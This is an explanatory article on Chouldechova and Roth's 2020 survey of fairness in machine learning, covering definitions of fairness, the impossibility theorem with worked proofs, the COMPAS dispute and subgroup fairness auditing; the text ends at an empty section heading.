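# Chouldechova and Roth's survey of fairness in machine learning (Communications of the ACM, 2020)

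## What the survey is and the two kinds of fairness it compares

*A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* is an eight-page review article by the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova and the computer scientist Aaron Roth. It appeared in the May 2020 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, the monthly magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. The article surveys research on how programs that learn from data come to treat people unfairly and what programmers can do about it.

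Machine learning fits a prediction rule to past examples. Lenders use such rules to screen loan applicants, police forces to decide where to send officers, and courts to inform bail and parole decisions. Researchers have repeatedly found that the rules can absorb human prejudice from the examples and add distortions of their own. Papers on the problem had been appearing in small numbers since at least 2008. By 2018 there were enough to fill a dedicated conference, and Chouldechova and Roth set out to survey the research.

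Their conclusions, which CACM prints as three "key insights", are modest:

- The literature is enormous and growing quickly, but understanding of the basic questions is still at an early stage.
- Nobody has found an entirely compelling definition of fairness, and most work covers only supervised learning (learning from examples that come with the right answer) in settings that do not change.
- Many questions remain open: how to account for the effects of an intervention when conditions change, how to learn from data that human bias has contaminated, and how to define fairness so that it promises something to each individual and people can still act on it.

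In 2020 Chouldechova was an assistant professor of statistics and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University. Roth was an associate professor of computer science at the University of Pennsylvania and had written a book on the subject, *The Ethical Algorithm*, with Michael Kearns. Microsoft Research has since listed the survey among its publications, which suggests that Chouldechova has moved there.

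### From a Philadelphia workshop to CACM

The article grew out of a workshop that Chouldechova and Roth led in Philadelphia on 18 and 19 March 2018. The Computing Community Consortium (CCC), a US body that brings computing researchers together to set long-range research agendas, hosted the workshop. About 50 people from universities, companies and government attended.

The organisers explained on the workshop's page, the CCC's *Fair Representations and Fair Interactive Learning*, that they had narrowed the meeting to two themes because "fairness" and "machine learning" both mean many things. Interactive learning covers systems whose actions affect the data they later collect or the world they operate in. A predictive policing program, for example, collects more data on crime in the areas where it has already sent officers. Fair representation learning means transforming the data before training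 a model on it, to keep the information needed for the task and remove whatever would reveal a protected trait such as race.

The survey has five headings for open problems. One is fair representations, and two others concern systems that change their surroundings or learn as they go. These topics make up a larger share of the headings than they did of the field's work. Chouldechova and Roth point out that nearly all of that work was on batch classification, in which a system learns once from a fixed, labelled dataset and then sorts new cases into classes.

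The emphasis on theory also comes from the workshop. Chouldechova and Roth say that they did not try to cover the whole field, much of which is empirical, and that they concentrated on theoretical work that could give it a scientific foundation. Cynthia Dwork, a computer scientist who helped found the field, spoke warmly of the workshop at the *CCC Spring Council Meeting 2018* and, according to the minutes, described it as concentrated on "the science and the math rather than the problems of fairness". The workshop included a panel on practice and policy, with Richard Berk, Solon Barocas, Kristian Lum, Andrew Selbst and Jon Kleinberg, but the article has no section on law or policy and does not estimate how often systems in actual use discriminate.

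The text took about two years to reach CACM's readers. A draft was out for comment by July 2018. The council seems to have been still pressing Roth for the report in September, since the notes of a *CCC Council Call* (2018) include "Keep pinging Aaron". The finished report, *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018), is dated 23 October 2018. In slides for its November meeting, the Computing Community Consortium (2018) listed the CACM paper as submitted. CACM published *A snapshot of the frontiers of fairness in machine learning* online on 20 April 2020 and in print in the May issue, on pages 82 to 89.

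The CACM version differs little from the 2018 report. It has key insights in place of a full abstract, and it adds a sentence cautioning that it is not an exhaustive account. Both versions cite the same 65 works, though the CACM list gives a journal or conference for some that the report cited as preprints. The CACM version also repeats unchanged the remark that "the last two years" had seen an explosion of interest, which therefore refers to roughly 2016 to 2018.

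The survey describes the field as it stood in autumn 2018, but people still learn from it. Data, Responsibly (2024), a reader for a university course, includes it among the core texts on algorithmic fairness. The CACM version contains a citation error introduced during production. It cites reference 42 for an experimental test of fairness across many subgroups, but the 2018 report shows that the intended paper is the one now numbered 41.

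The authors were also surveying their own work. Roth co-wrote 12 of the 65 references, including the source of one of the two definitions of individual fairness that the article compares, and Chouldechova wrote one of the two papers behind the best-known theorem in the article. Judging by their assessment of individual fairness, this does not seem to have made them lenient.

### Three causes of unfairness

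Before defining fairness, Chouldechova and Roth describe three ways an ordinary learning method, used with no ill intent, can produce results most people would call unfair.

**Bias encoded in data.** A court considering a prisoner's release wants to know whether the prisoner will commit another crime, but the available data records only who was arrested. Arrests depend on where the police look as well as on who offends. Chouldechova and Roth write that there is reason to believe arrest data, especially for drug crimes, is skewed toward minority populations whom the police watch more closely. A learning method reproduces the patterns in its data, including this skew.

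**Minimising average error.** The second example is a college that predicts students' performance from their SAT scores. Suppose students in the majority hire tutors, sit the exam several times and report only their best score, while students in the minority do none of this. A minority student with 1150 may then be as well prepared as a majority student with 1250, but a rule that cannot use group membership has to apply the same cut-off to everybody.

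Suppose, for illustration, that the majority makes up 90% of applicants and that the wrong cut-off raises a group's error rate by ten percentage points. Using the wrong cut-off for the majority then adds nine points to the overall error, while using the wrong one for the minority adds one. A method that minimises overall error will therefore choose the cut-off that suits the majority, which raises the minority's error rate by ten points. This requires no prejudice in the data, only that the groups differ in size and in which cut-off suits them. Chouldechova and Roth note that a determined effort to gather more data can partly relieve the problem.

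A court finds out whether a prisoner reoffends only if it releases the prisoner. A doctor sees how well a drug works only in patients who take it. In such cases, past decisions determine what an algorithm can learn, and a mistaken refusal may never be discovered. The standard remedy is exploration, which means sometimes taking an action that looks worse now to learn from its outcome. Chouldechova and Roth raise two ethical concerns about it. The burden of exploration may fall mainly on one part of the population. But if doctors consider it immoral to give any patient a treatment they believe is inferior, learning slows, which may be unfair to others.

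The three causes need different remedies. More data of the same kind can help with the SAT problem, but more arrest records only reproduce the skew more precisely. No amount of data on the prisoners the court released can show what the unreleased ones would have done unless someone makes an assumption about how the two groups compare.

### The definitions the survey leaves out

Chouldechova and Roth sort most definitions of fairness into two families, statistical and individual. A third family, causal definitions, depends on whether a protected trait caused a decision, such as whether a bank that refused an applicant would still have refused the same person if they had been of another race. In a footnote, Chouldechova and Roth say they deliberately left these out because the topic would be "the subject of its own CCC visioning workshop".

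The consortium appears never to have held that workshop. Slides for the July 2018 *CCC Council Meeting* (2018) already describe a plan on "Interoperability and causality in fairness" as "tabled for now", three months before the report came out. Yet in May 2020 the footnote still listed the workshop as upcoming. Neither the Computing Community Consortium's *2018 Visioning Activities* nor its *2019 Visioning Activities* includes it. A fairness workshop did follow in May 2019, but it was about economics. Douglas (2019) announced its results that September in *Economics and Fairness Workshop Report Released*. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, hosted a meeting on causal fairness, *Algorithmic Fairness through the Lens of Causality and Interpretability*, in 2020.

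The survey has a gap because neither of its two families of fairness definitions uses causal reasoning. Two months after the Philadelphia workshop, Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) argued in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that any approach that aims to be fair needs such reasoning. If they are right, neither family is enough by itself. Chouldechova and Roth partly concede the point later in the article, where they suggest that causal tools may offer a principled way to reason about what the data would look like in a fairer world.

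### Statistical fairness

A statistical definition of fairness starts from a small number of protected groups, such as racial groups, and requires some average to be equal, or nearly equal, across them. The common averages can all be calculated from one table of predictions and outcomes. For example, a classifier might predict whether each of 100 prisoners will reoffend. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes the court eventually learns whether each prisoner reoffended.

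| | Reoffend | Do not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier predicts reoffending | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Classifier predicts no reoffending | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Half of these prisoners reoffend, so the base rate, the share of the group that truly has the outcome, is 50%. Four measures follow.

| Measure | Definition | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Positive classification rate | Share of all people for whom the classifier predicts the outcome | 40/100 = 40% |
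| False positive rate | Among people without the outcome, the share wrongly predicted to have it | 10/50 = 20% |
| False negative rate | Among people with the outcome, the share wrongly predicted not to have it | 20/50 = 40% |
| Positive predictive value | Among people predicted to have the outcome, the share who do | 30/40 = 75% |

An auditor checks a classifier for fairness by drawing up the same table for each protected group and comparing the results. Statistical parity requires equal positive classification rates across groups. Equalized odds requires both the false positive rate and the false negative rate to match across groups. Positive predictive value is closely related to calibration, which applies to systems that give a risk score instead of a yes or no. A score is calibrated if, among people given a predicted risk of *p*, a share *p* have the outcome.

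Which error is harmful depends on how the prediction is used. A false positive in this table may keep someone in prison who would not have committed a crime. When a bank predicts repayment, a false negative harms the applicant, because the bank refuses a loan to someone who would have repaid it.

Chouldechova and Roth see two attractions in this family besides its simplicity. A classifier can satisfy its definitions without any assumptions about the data, and it is easy to verify that the classifier does so. For example, if a court ignores every fact about the prisoners and flags each with probability 40%, then every group has positive classification and false positive rates of 40% and a false negative rate of 60%, whatever the data look like. Such a lottery is useless for prediction, and the main difficulty is keeping the rates equal while predicting well. That can be a computationally hard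 problem, though they point to several practical algorithms for it.

Positive predictive value is the exception, because under a lottery it equals each group's base rate and so differs when base rates differ. More generally, outside trivial cases, no classifier can equalise false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive value across groups all at once.

The survey's first cause of unfairness also qualifies the claim that these definitions are easy to verify. Three of the four measures use recorded outcomes, which can be wrong. Suppose 40 people reoffend in each of two groups of 100, and the police arrest 30 of them in one group and 15 in the other. A classifier that predicted arrests perfectly would have no false positives, no false negatives and a positive predictive value of 100% in both groups when checked against arrest records. Yet it would flag twice as many people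 in the more heavily policed group, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. Only statistical parity, which doesn't use outcomes, would show the difference.

Chouldechova and Roth's main objection is that statistical definitions protect the average member of a group rather than any actual person. Suppose a firm interviews one man in ten and one woman in ten, but chooses the ablest men and picks the women at random. It satisfies statistical parity but is unfair to able women. Requiring equal false positive rates has a similar problem, because all the mistakes within a group may fall on one part of it. When the consortium's council discussed the workshop, council member Sampath Kannan pointed out that a system can be fair to women and to African Americans but still be unfair to African American women. Requiring parity for a very large number of overlapping subgroups reduces the problem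 but doesn't eliminate it.

### Individual fairness

Individual definitions place a constraint on pairs of people instead of on averages. The survey compares two of them.

Cynthia Dwork, Moritz Hardt, Toniann Pitassi and colleagues proposed the older one in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012). Its slogan is that similar people should receive similar treatment. To make this exact, they need a similarity metric, a function *d*(*x*, *y*) that gives the distance between two people for the task at hand: zero if they are alike in every respect that matters, and larger the more they differ. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that person *x* gets a favourable decision. For yes-or-no decisions the requirement is then

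|*p*(*x*) − *p*(*y*)| ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*) for every pair *x*, *y*.

If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of getting the loan, the other's chance must be between 60% and 80%. A bank that approves only applicants above a fixed score gives every applicant a probability of either 1 or 0, so it breaks the rule whenever two applicants on opposite sides of the cutoff are less than 1 apart. To comply, it has to let the chance of approval rise gradually with the score.

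The definition's effect depends on the metric. The bank must treat all applicants identically if *d* is zero for every pair, but may treat them however it likes if *d* is 1 for every pair. Dwork and colleagues left the metric to be settled case by case. Chouldechova and Roth see a difficulty in this, because the definition needs a metric that people agree on, and finding one would seem to require solving a hard problem of fairness first. In the SAT example, measuring the distance between a tutored student with 1250 and an untutored one with 1150 requires first deciding how much a tutor's help should count, which is the question at issue.

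The other definition comes from Matthew Joseph, Michael Kearns, Jamie Morgenstern and Roth, in *Fairness in Learning: Classic and Contextual Bandits* (2016). Under this definition, an algorithm should not favour a less qualified person over a more qualified one. It may set *p*(*x*) > *p*(*y*) only if *q*(*x*) > *q*(*y*), where *q*(*x*) is a person's true expected quality, such as the chance that an applicant will repay. This must hold, with high probability, in every round of decisions, including the early rounds when the algorithm has almost no data. The algorithm must therefore give applicants equal chances until it has enough evidence to tell them apart.

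A lending policy can satisfy one definition and violate the other. Suppose a bank knew every applicant's true quality, lent to the best hundred and refused the hundred-and-first. Joseph and colleagues' 2016 rule allows this, since everyone who got a loan was better qualified than everyone who did not. Dwork and colleagues' 2012 rule forbids it if the hundredth and hundred-and-first applicants are nearly alike. Dwork and colleagues' rule does allow a bank to give the weaker of two applicants a slightly better chance of a loan, as long as the difference in their chances is no greater than the distance between them, while Joseph and colleagues' rule never allows this.

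Joseph and colleagues' definition needs no similarity metric, but it does require an assumption about how quality depends on an applicant's features. The algorithm observes only outcomes, not true quality, and only for the people it selected. If quality could depend on features in any way, the algorithm could learn nothing from one borrower's repayment about an applicant with a different income and history. It would have no basis for preferring anyone and would have to choose by lottery. To avoid this, it might assume that the chance of repayment is a weighted sum of a few known features. Chouldechova and Roth call such assumptions strong, and the guarantee fails where the assumed form is wrong. Biased records are a further problem, because an algorithm that learns "quality" from arrests will rank people by their exposure to the police.

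An auditor who has the table can compute a statistical measure in minutes. To check either individual definition, the auditor would need an agreed metric or knowledge of everyone's true quality, and neither is usually available. Because of these obstacles, Chouldechova and Roth thought it was still unclear "whether individual notions of fairness can be made practical", including Roth's own.

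## The impossibility theorem and the debate over it in CACM

Chouldechova and Roth cover the field's best-known theorem in one sentence and give no proof. Chouldechova proved one version of it, and Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved another, both published in 2017. Either version can be proved with school algebra, and working through the proof shows how large the conflict between the measures is.

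### The proof for yes-or-no predictions

Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, and call a person "flagged" if the classifier predicts the outcome for them.

1. In the group, *pN* people have the outcome. The classifier flags all of them except the false negatives, which makes *pN* × (1 − FNR) correct flags.
2. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct. So for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones.
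3. The false positive rate (FPR) is the number of wrong flags divided by the (1 − *p*)*N* people without the outcome.

Putting the steps together gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate (FNR), the last two factors are the same for both. Their false positive rates are then proportional to *p*/(1 − *p*), the odds of the outcome. Suppose a classifier has a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40% in two groups of 1,000 prisoners.

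| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 300 (30%) |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| All flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 ≈ 17% |

A prisoner in group A who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely as one in group B to be flagged. A different classifier could have false positive and false negative rates of 40% in both groups. In group B, it would correctly flag 180 people and wrongly flag 280, giving a PPV of 39%, compared with 60% in group A. A flagged person in group B would therefore be less likely to reoffend than a flagged person in group A.

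All three measures can match only in these cases:

- The base rates are equal.
- The classifier makes no false positives. Perfect prediction is one example, but a classifier that caught 60% of reoffenders in each group and flagged nobody else would also qualify.
- Every flag is wrong. PPV is then zero and FNR is 100% in both groups, and the false positive rate can take any value. Such a classifier is worse than useless.

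### The proof for risk scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan considered scores between 0 and 1 instead of flags. Raghavan (2024) restated their three conditions for CACM's readers in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*. The score must be calibrated within each group. The average score of people who have the outcome must be the same in both groups (balance for the positive class), and so must the average score of people who do not have it (balance for the negative class).

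Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give a short proof that these conditions conflict. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate. Let *m*₁ be the average score of people with the outcome and *m*₀ the average score of those without it. By the two balance conditions these are the same in both groups, so in each group

*p* = *p* *m*₁ + (1 − *p*) *m*₀.

Subtracting group B's equation from group A's leaves

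*p*_A − *p*_B = (*p*_A − *p*_B)(*m*₁ − *m*₀).

If the base rates differ, *m*₁ − *m*₀ must equal 1. Scores range from 0 to 1, so everyone with the outcome must score 1 and everyone else 0. The only exceptions are therefore equal base rates and perfect prediction.

The exception for classifiers without false positives does not apply here, because the people they do not flag also need a calibrated score. In the example above, a classifier that flagged 60% of reoffenders and nobody else would leave 700 people unflagged in group A, of whom 200 reoffend, and 820 in group B, of whom 120 reoffend. Their calibrated scores would be 0.29 and 0.15, so people who do not reoffend would score about twice as high in group A as in group B.

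Raghavan notes that the theorem also holds approximately: if the three conditions nearly hold, then either prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The same algebra puts a number on "nearly". If the score is exactly calibrated and each balance condition is off by at most *ε*, then

|*p*_A − *p*_B| × (1 − (*m*₁ − *m*₀)) ≤ *ε*,

with the averages taken in either group. For base rates of 50% and 30% and a tolerance of 0.05, people who reoffend must score at least 0.75 higher on average than people who do not. Few predictions of human behaviour come close to that.

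### The COMPAS dispute

Both proofs came out of an argument about COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Judges used the scores to decide whom to hold before trial. In May 2016 the news outlet ProPublica compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with later arrests. Among defendants with no later arrest, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Among those who were arrested again, it had given low scores to white defendants more often than to Black ones.

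Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measures. It said that among defendants with the same score, about the same share in both groups were later arrested. According to Raghavan, the two sides agreed about the data but disagreed about which measure of bias was right.

The theorem explains how both could be correct. Arrest rates in the Broward data differed by race and the scores were far from perfect, so a calibrated system was bound to have unequal error rates. Northpointe's own analysis put the scores' AUC at about 0.7, which means that a randomly chosen defendant who was arrested again had a 70% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen one who was not, compared with 50% for guessing.

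The theorem does not settle who was right, since Northpointe could have given up some calibration to bring the error rates closer together. It is also no reason to prefer judges to software, because it applies to predictions whoever makes them, and a judge who estimates risk without a computer faces the same conflict.

The conflict was also known long before COMPAS. Matsui Smola and Smola point out that scholars of school and job testing had proposed competing definitions of fairness by the 1970s and proved them incompatible. Chouldechova and Roth trace the machine learning literature back only to 2008, so their account of the field's growth does not cover this earlier work.

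### What the measures assume about the data

The base rates in the COMPAS dispute were rates of arrest, which may not match rates of crime. In *The (Im)possibility of Fairness* (CACM, April 2021), Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian argued that every fairness measure depends on a belief about such gaps. They distinguished the construct space, the traits and outcomes that ought to matter, from the observed space, the measurements that stand in for them. A student's potential belongs to the construct space and first-year grades to the observed space. Chouldechova and Roth had already described this distinction, citing a 2016 version of the paper.

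The CACM article adds two opposing worldviews. Under "what you see is what you get", measurement preserves people's true relative positions, while under "structural bias" it distorts some groups more than others. People who hold the second view usually also assume that the groups are essentially alike in the construct space, or that decisions should treat them as if they were.

Friedler and colleagues conclude that methods for individual fairness achieve their goal only under the first worldview, and that methods for group fairness prevent discrimination only under the second. This challenges the survey, in which Chouldechova and Roth ask whether researchers can get "the best of both worlds" from statistical and individual definitions. If Friedler and colleagues are right, the two families serve different goals, and a designer has to decide what to believe about the data before choosing between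 them.

They also say that the impossibility theorem holds only under the "what you see is what you get" worldview, because error rates and calibration both treat recorded outcomes as true. The algebra works for any set of records, however biased, but whether the result matters depends on the worldview. In the earlier example, two groups reoffend equally often but are policed unequally. The three measures conflict when base rates are calculated from arrests, at 30% and 15%, but they need not conflict when the rates are calculated from actual offences, since both are then 40%. A court has only the arrest records, and it cannot tell from them whether the groups offend equally.

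### Three responses to the conflict

Raghavan's article, published in CACM in January 2024, reviews other researchers' responses to the theorem, which fall into three kinds: relax the measures, decide which measure matters most, or change the decision that depends on the prediction. Neither Raghavan nor Friedler and colleagues cite the 2020 survey, though both articles cite the two original proofs.

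**Relaxing the measures.** Reich and Vijaykumar showed that a calibrated score can lead to equal error rates when a cut-off turns it into yes-or-no decisions. This doesn't contradict Chouldechova's identity, because the resulting flags will still have different PPVs when base rates differ. The result also requires the decision-maker to apply the cut-off mechanically. Other researchers let the classifier pass some cases to a human. If the cases it keeps have equal base rates in both groups, it can satisfy every measure on those cases, but the full set of decisions, including the human's, is still subject to the theorem.

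*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops the assumption that people behave the same way whatever the classifier does. It proves that when people adjust their behaviour to the classifier, equal error rates and equal PPVs can hold together, even if the groups differ substantially in other ways. The proof shows that such a classifier is possible in the model, but not how often one could be built for a real court or bank.

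Many designers of risk tools rank calibration above the other fairness measures because they see their job as giving decision-makers accurate information. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that error rates depend on people who are far from the cut-off. If group B in the example above gained 700 people who would never reoffend and whom the classifier never flagged, the group's false positive rate would fall from 17% to under 9%, even though the classifier had not changed how it treated anyone.

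On the other side, Chouldechova's 2017 paper showed that when a high-risk label harms the people who receive it, unequal error rates put more of the harm on one group. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that calibration concerns what to believe, while fairness concerns what to do. She prefers to compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives, since it reflects how a decision-maker weighs the two mistakes. In the worked example this ratio is 1 in both groups (200 to 200 and 120 to 120), so it would not suggest unfairness, even though the false positive rates are 40% and 17%. So people who agree that errors matter more than calibration can still disagree about whether a particular classifier is fair.

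Some scholars conclude that courts should not punish or detain people on the basis of forecasts at all. Others would keep the forecasts but use them to offer help. Sandra Mayson, for example, proposes treating a high risk score as a sign that someone needs support. The predictions would still be miscalibrated or have unequal error rates, but wrongly offering someone help does less harm than wrongly jailing them.

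This last response goes furthest beyond the survey. Chouldechova and Roth mention the theorem as one weakness of statistical definitions and then look for better definitions. Raghavan also treats the theorem as a reason to ask whether a prediction should decide the matter at all.

CACM's February 2024 issue carried an article with a broader set of doubts. It describes eight limits of technical approaches to fairness:

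- Recorded outcomes may be biased, so error rates computed from them may be too.
- Sorting people into groups hides differences within the groups.
- Measuring bias requires sensitive data about people.
- No single definition of fairness suits every case.
- Auditors look only for biases they have thought of.
- A solution for one setting often fails in another.
- The algorithm is only part of the decision process.
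- Companies can choose whichever definition suits them.

The first two also appear in the survey. The third qualifies the survey's claim that statistical definitions are easy to verify, because an auditor cannot compare groups without knowing who belongs to them, and people are often reluctant to disclose their sexuality or ethnicity. Chouldechova and Roth present the field's weaknesses as open research questions, while the 2024 article treats its eight limits as obstacles that AI research cannot remove by itself.

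### Whether small tolerances remove the conflict

The theorem rules out exact equality, which few practitioners ask for. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, tested what happens if the measures only have to be close. They counted the combinations of PPV, false positive rate and false negative rate that two groups could have, in steps of one percentage point. They found 3,640 combinations when the measures had to be equal, all for groups with equal base rates, and 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. A tolerance of 5 points allowed solutions when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and in some cases by up to 20.

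They then used five real datasets, covering school exams, loans, diabetes, employment and other outcomes. For each of 32 combinations of dataset, outcome and protected trait, they searched for a selection of people that nearly equalised all three measures without lowering precision. Only three combinations had no solution for any number of people selected. Success depended on more than the gap in base rates. One failure had a gap of only 6 points, between 4% and 11%, while New York travel-time data had solutions despite a 21-point gap, with base rates closer to 50%.

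These results show only that suitable selections exist. The search used the true outcomes, which a real classifier has to predict. Bell and colleagues leave open how to find a model that makes such selections.

The worked example also suggests that meeting all three measures within a tolerance can make a classifier less useful. If PPV and FNR each differ by five points, so that group A has a PPV of 65% and an FNR of 45% while group B keeps 60% and 40%, the gap in false positive rates shrinks from 23 points to about 12. One way to bring it under five points is to flag far fewer people. If the classifier catches only 20% of reoffenders in group A and 25% in group B, the false positive rates are about 11% and 7%. All three measures are then within five points, but the court misses at least three-quarters of the people who will reoffend, and people who would not reoffend are still one and a half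 times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. Bell and colleagues likewise found that selecting fewer people can make fair solutions easier to find. Selecting fewer people suits a school with a few tutoring places better than a court that has to decide about everyone.

The best reply to Bell and colleagues is an equation that explains when their optimism is justified. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, consider scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole. They add up miscalibration within groups and imbalance between groups, with weights that depend on how many people of both groups are affected, and prove that

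total unfairness = mean squared error × (group A's share of people with the outcome − its share of people without it).

In the worked example, group A makes up 62.5% of the people who reoffend and about 41.7% of those who do not, so the total is about 0.21 times the mean squared error. Adjusting the score without changing its accuracy can only shift unfairness from one measure to another, and an adjustment that makes it less accurate increases the total. Reducing the total without changing the groups themselves requires more accurate predictions. This fits Bell and colleagues' finding that more accurate models leave more room for fair solutions.

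The total is a net figure, however, so unfairness against group A on one measure can cancel unfairness against group B on another. The measures can all be nearly equal only if the total is small, but a small total does not guarantee that they are. Small tolerances therefore help most where predictions are good or the groups are similar. COMPAS, with an AUC of 0.7 and unequal arrest rates, was a poor candidate for them.

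### Whether algorithms are the right thing to measure

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2026) makes a more basic objection to the whole debate. Narayanan argues that fairness is a property of the entire system that makes a decision, including its officials, rules and appeals, and that the algorithm's statistics show little about what happens to people. Narayanan is a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning and has since become disillusioned with the field.

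One argument is a thought experiment in which ProPublica finds no racial disparity in COMPAS. People could still question whether a state may lock someone up for crimes they have not committed, and no comparison between groups can answer that. Hiring software raises a similar problem. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let independent auditors check whether its products predict job performance. When journalists tested one tool that rates applicants from video, adding a bookshelf to the background raised the score.

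The strongest evidence comes from Kentucky, where introducing risk scores benefited white defendants more than Black ones. Judges in mostly white rural counties responded to the scores by relaxing bail more than judges in racially mixed cities did, while Black and white defendants in the same county saw similar increases in release. The scores were no more biased than the judges had been, and an audit of the algorithm alone would have missed the disparity.

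Raghavan's article, though published earlier, contains a good reply: measures that cannot prove a system fair may still expose one that is badly unfair. Narayanan largely accepts this. The textbook recommends using the measures as diagnostics and never as constraints, and the essay credits public scrutiny with getting some discriminatory systems fixed or withdrawn, such as a résumé screener that Amazon scrapped. The Kentucky finding itself comes from comparing release rates between racial groups, which is a statistical measure applied to the judges' decisions instead of the scores. The case is therefore a good reason to measure the whole system rather than give up the measures.

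Matsui Smola and Smola give a mathematical reason not to treat a passed audit as proof of fairness. They show that if two groups' data differ at all, a model can pass any finite list of fairness tests of a broad type and still fail some further test. Unlike the older theorems, this result holds even when base rates are equal. The further test may compare something nobody cares about, so failing it doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has been wronged. But the result does mean that an auditor has to decide which differences matter, however many tests the audit includes.

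These tests also cannot establish whether detention is justified. Narayanan cites a study by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between spending time in jail and being the victim of various crimes. They concluded from the answers that no existing risk tool can identify defendants dangerous enough to justify detaining them.

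## Open problem: guarantees that mean something to individuals

The survey's first open question is whether a definition of fairness can give individuals a meaningful guarantee while needing as few assumptions as statistical fairness. Chouldechova and Roth discuss two lines of work on this question. One applies statistical fairness to a very large number of groups. The other still requires similar people to be treated similarly, but doesn't require the designer to know the similarity metric perfectly.

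### Fairness gerrymandering

Gerrymandering is drawing electoral districts to favour one party. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, borrowed the word to describe classifiers that look fair on each protected trait separately but are very unfair to people with certain combinations of traits. Here is their example, with invented numbers for a lender with 400 applicants.

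| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants approved | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| White applicants approved | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A lender can refuse every Black woman and every white man, approve everyone else, and still have identical approval rates for men and women and for Black and white applicants. Comparing error rates by sex or by race would not expose this either. If half the applicants in each combination of race and sex would repay, the lender approves 50% of those who would not repay within each sex and each race, but either all or none of them within each combination.

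Such a result can occur without anyone intending it. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations after applying standard learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes tests from 2019 in which common methods for making classifiers fair often satisfied the usual group constraints but left substantial violations at the intersections of groups.

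An auditor cannot demand equal rates for every conceivable group, because any classifier that makes mistakes is unfair to the group of people it misclassified. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a fairly simple rule about protected traits can pick out, such as "Black and female". There can still be many such groups, since 20 yes-or-no traits give more than a million combinations.

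Their definition of subgroup fairness sets a tolerance *γ*. For approval rates, it requires that for every group *g* in the class

(share of the population in *g*) × |approval rate in *g* − overall approval rate| ≤ *γ*.

In the table, men as a whole score 0.5 × 0 = 0, while Black women score 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The version for false positive rates counts only people without the outcome.

The formula includes the group's size because nobody can measure a rate reliably from a handful of people. Including it weakens the protection for small groups. When *γ* is 0.01, the approval rate of a group that makes up half the population can differ from the overall rate by at most 2 percentage points. For a group that makes up 2% of the population, the difference can be as large as 50 points, and a group that makes up less than 1% has no protection.

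### Why auditing is hard, and how to train a fair classifier anyway

An auditor can check a short list of groups one by one, but with millions of groups, the auditor needs a way to search for the worst-treated one. Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is equivalent to a known learning problem.

The table shows why. The lender approves half of all applicants, so guessing its decisions by coin toss is right for about 200 of the 400. Guessing "refused" for Black women and "approved" for everyone else is right for 300. If a lender treats a group differently, membership in that group helps predict its decisions. Conversely, a rule that uses protected traits to predict the decisions better than chance identifies a group that the lender treats differently.

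Computer scientists call the task of finding such a rule weak agnostic learning. The rule has to beat chance, but the class doesn't have to contain a perfect rule. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fast algorithm always succeeds at this task, even for groups defined by simple combinations of traits, so no fast auditing algorithm always succeeds either.

This result concerns the worst case. Methods such as regression often solve these learning problems on real data, and a method that solves them on a given dataset can also audit a classifier on that dataset. But if the method finds no unfair group, one may still exist. Chouldechova and Roth list easy verification as an advantage of statistical fairness, but much of that advantage disappears when the class of groups is very large.

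To train a classifier, Kearns and colleagues set up a game between two programs, a Learner and an Auditor:

1. The Learner chooses the classifier with the lowest total of prediction error and fairness penalties.
2. The Auditor looks for the group with the largest violation. If the violation exceeds the tolerance, the Auditor adds a penalty for it.
3. After many rounds, the output is a random mixture of the classifiers that the Learner chose along the way.

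The mixture approaches the most accurate one that meets the tolerance for every group. One version of the game provably gets close in a reasonable number of steps if each program can solve its own learning problem. The experiments used a simpler version, which is guaranteed to converge only in the limit.

The test data described 1,994 US communities, and the task was to predict which ones had high rates of violent crime. The classifier used 122 features. The Auditor could form groups from weighted combinations of 18 features, mostly about race. Always predicting "low crime" would be wrong about 30% of the time. The trained classifiers ranged from about 12% error with an unfairness of 0.025 to about 21% error with none. Removing the unfairness therefore eliminated about half of the most accurate classifier's improvement over always predicting "low crime".

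These figures come from the classifiers' training data, and "none" means the Auditor's regression found no violation. The records also describe communities rather than individual people, so the experiment shows that the method can run but not how it would treat loan applicants or defendants.

### Multicalibration

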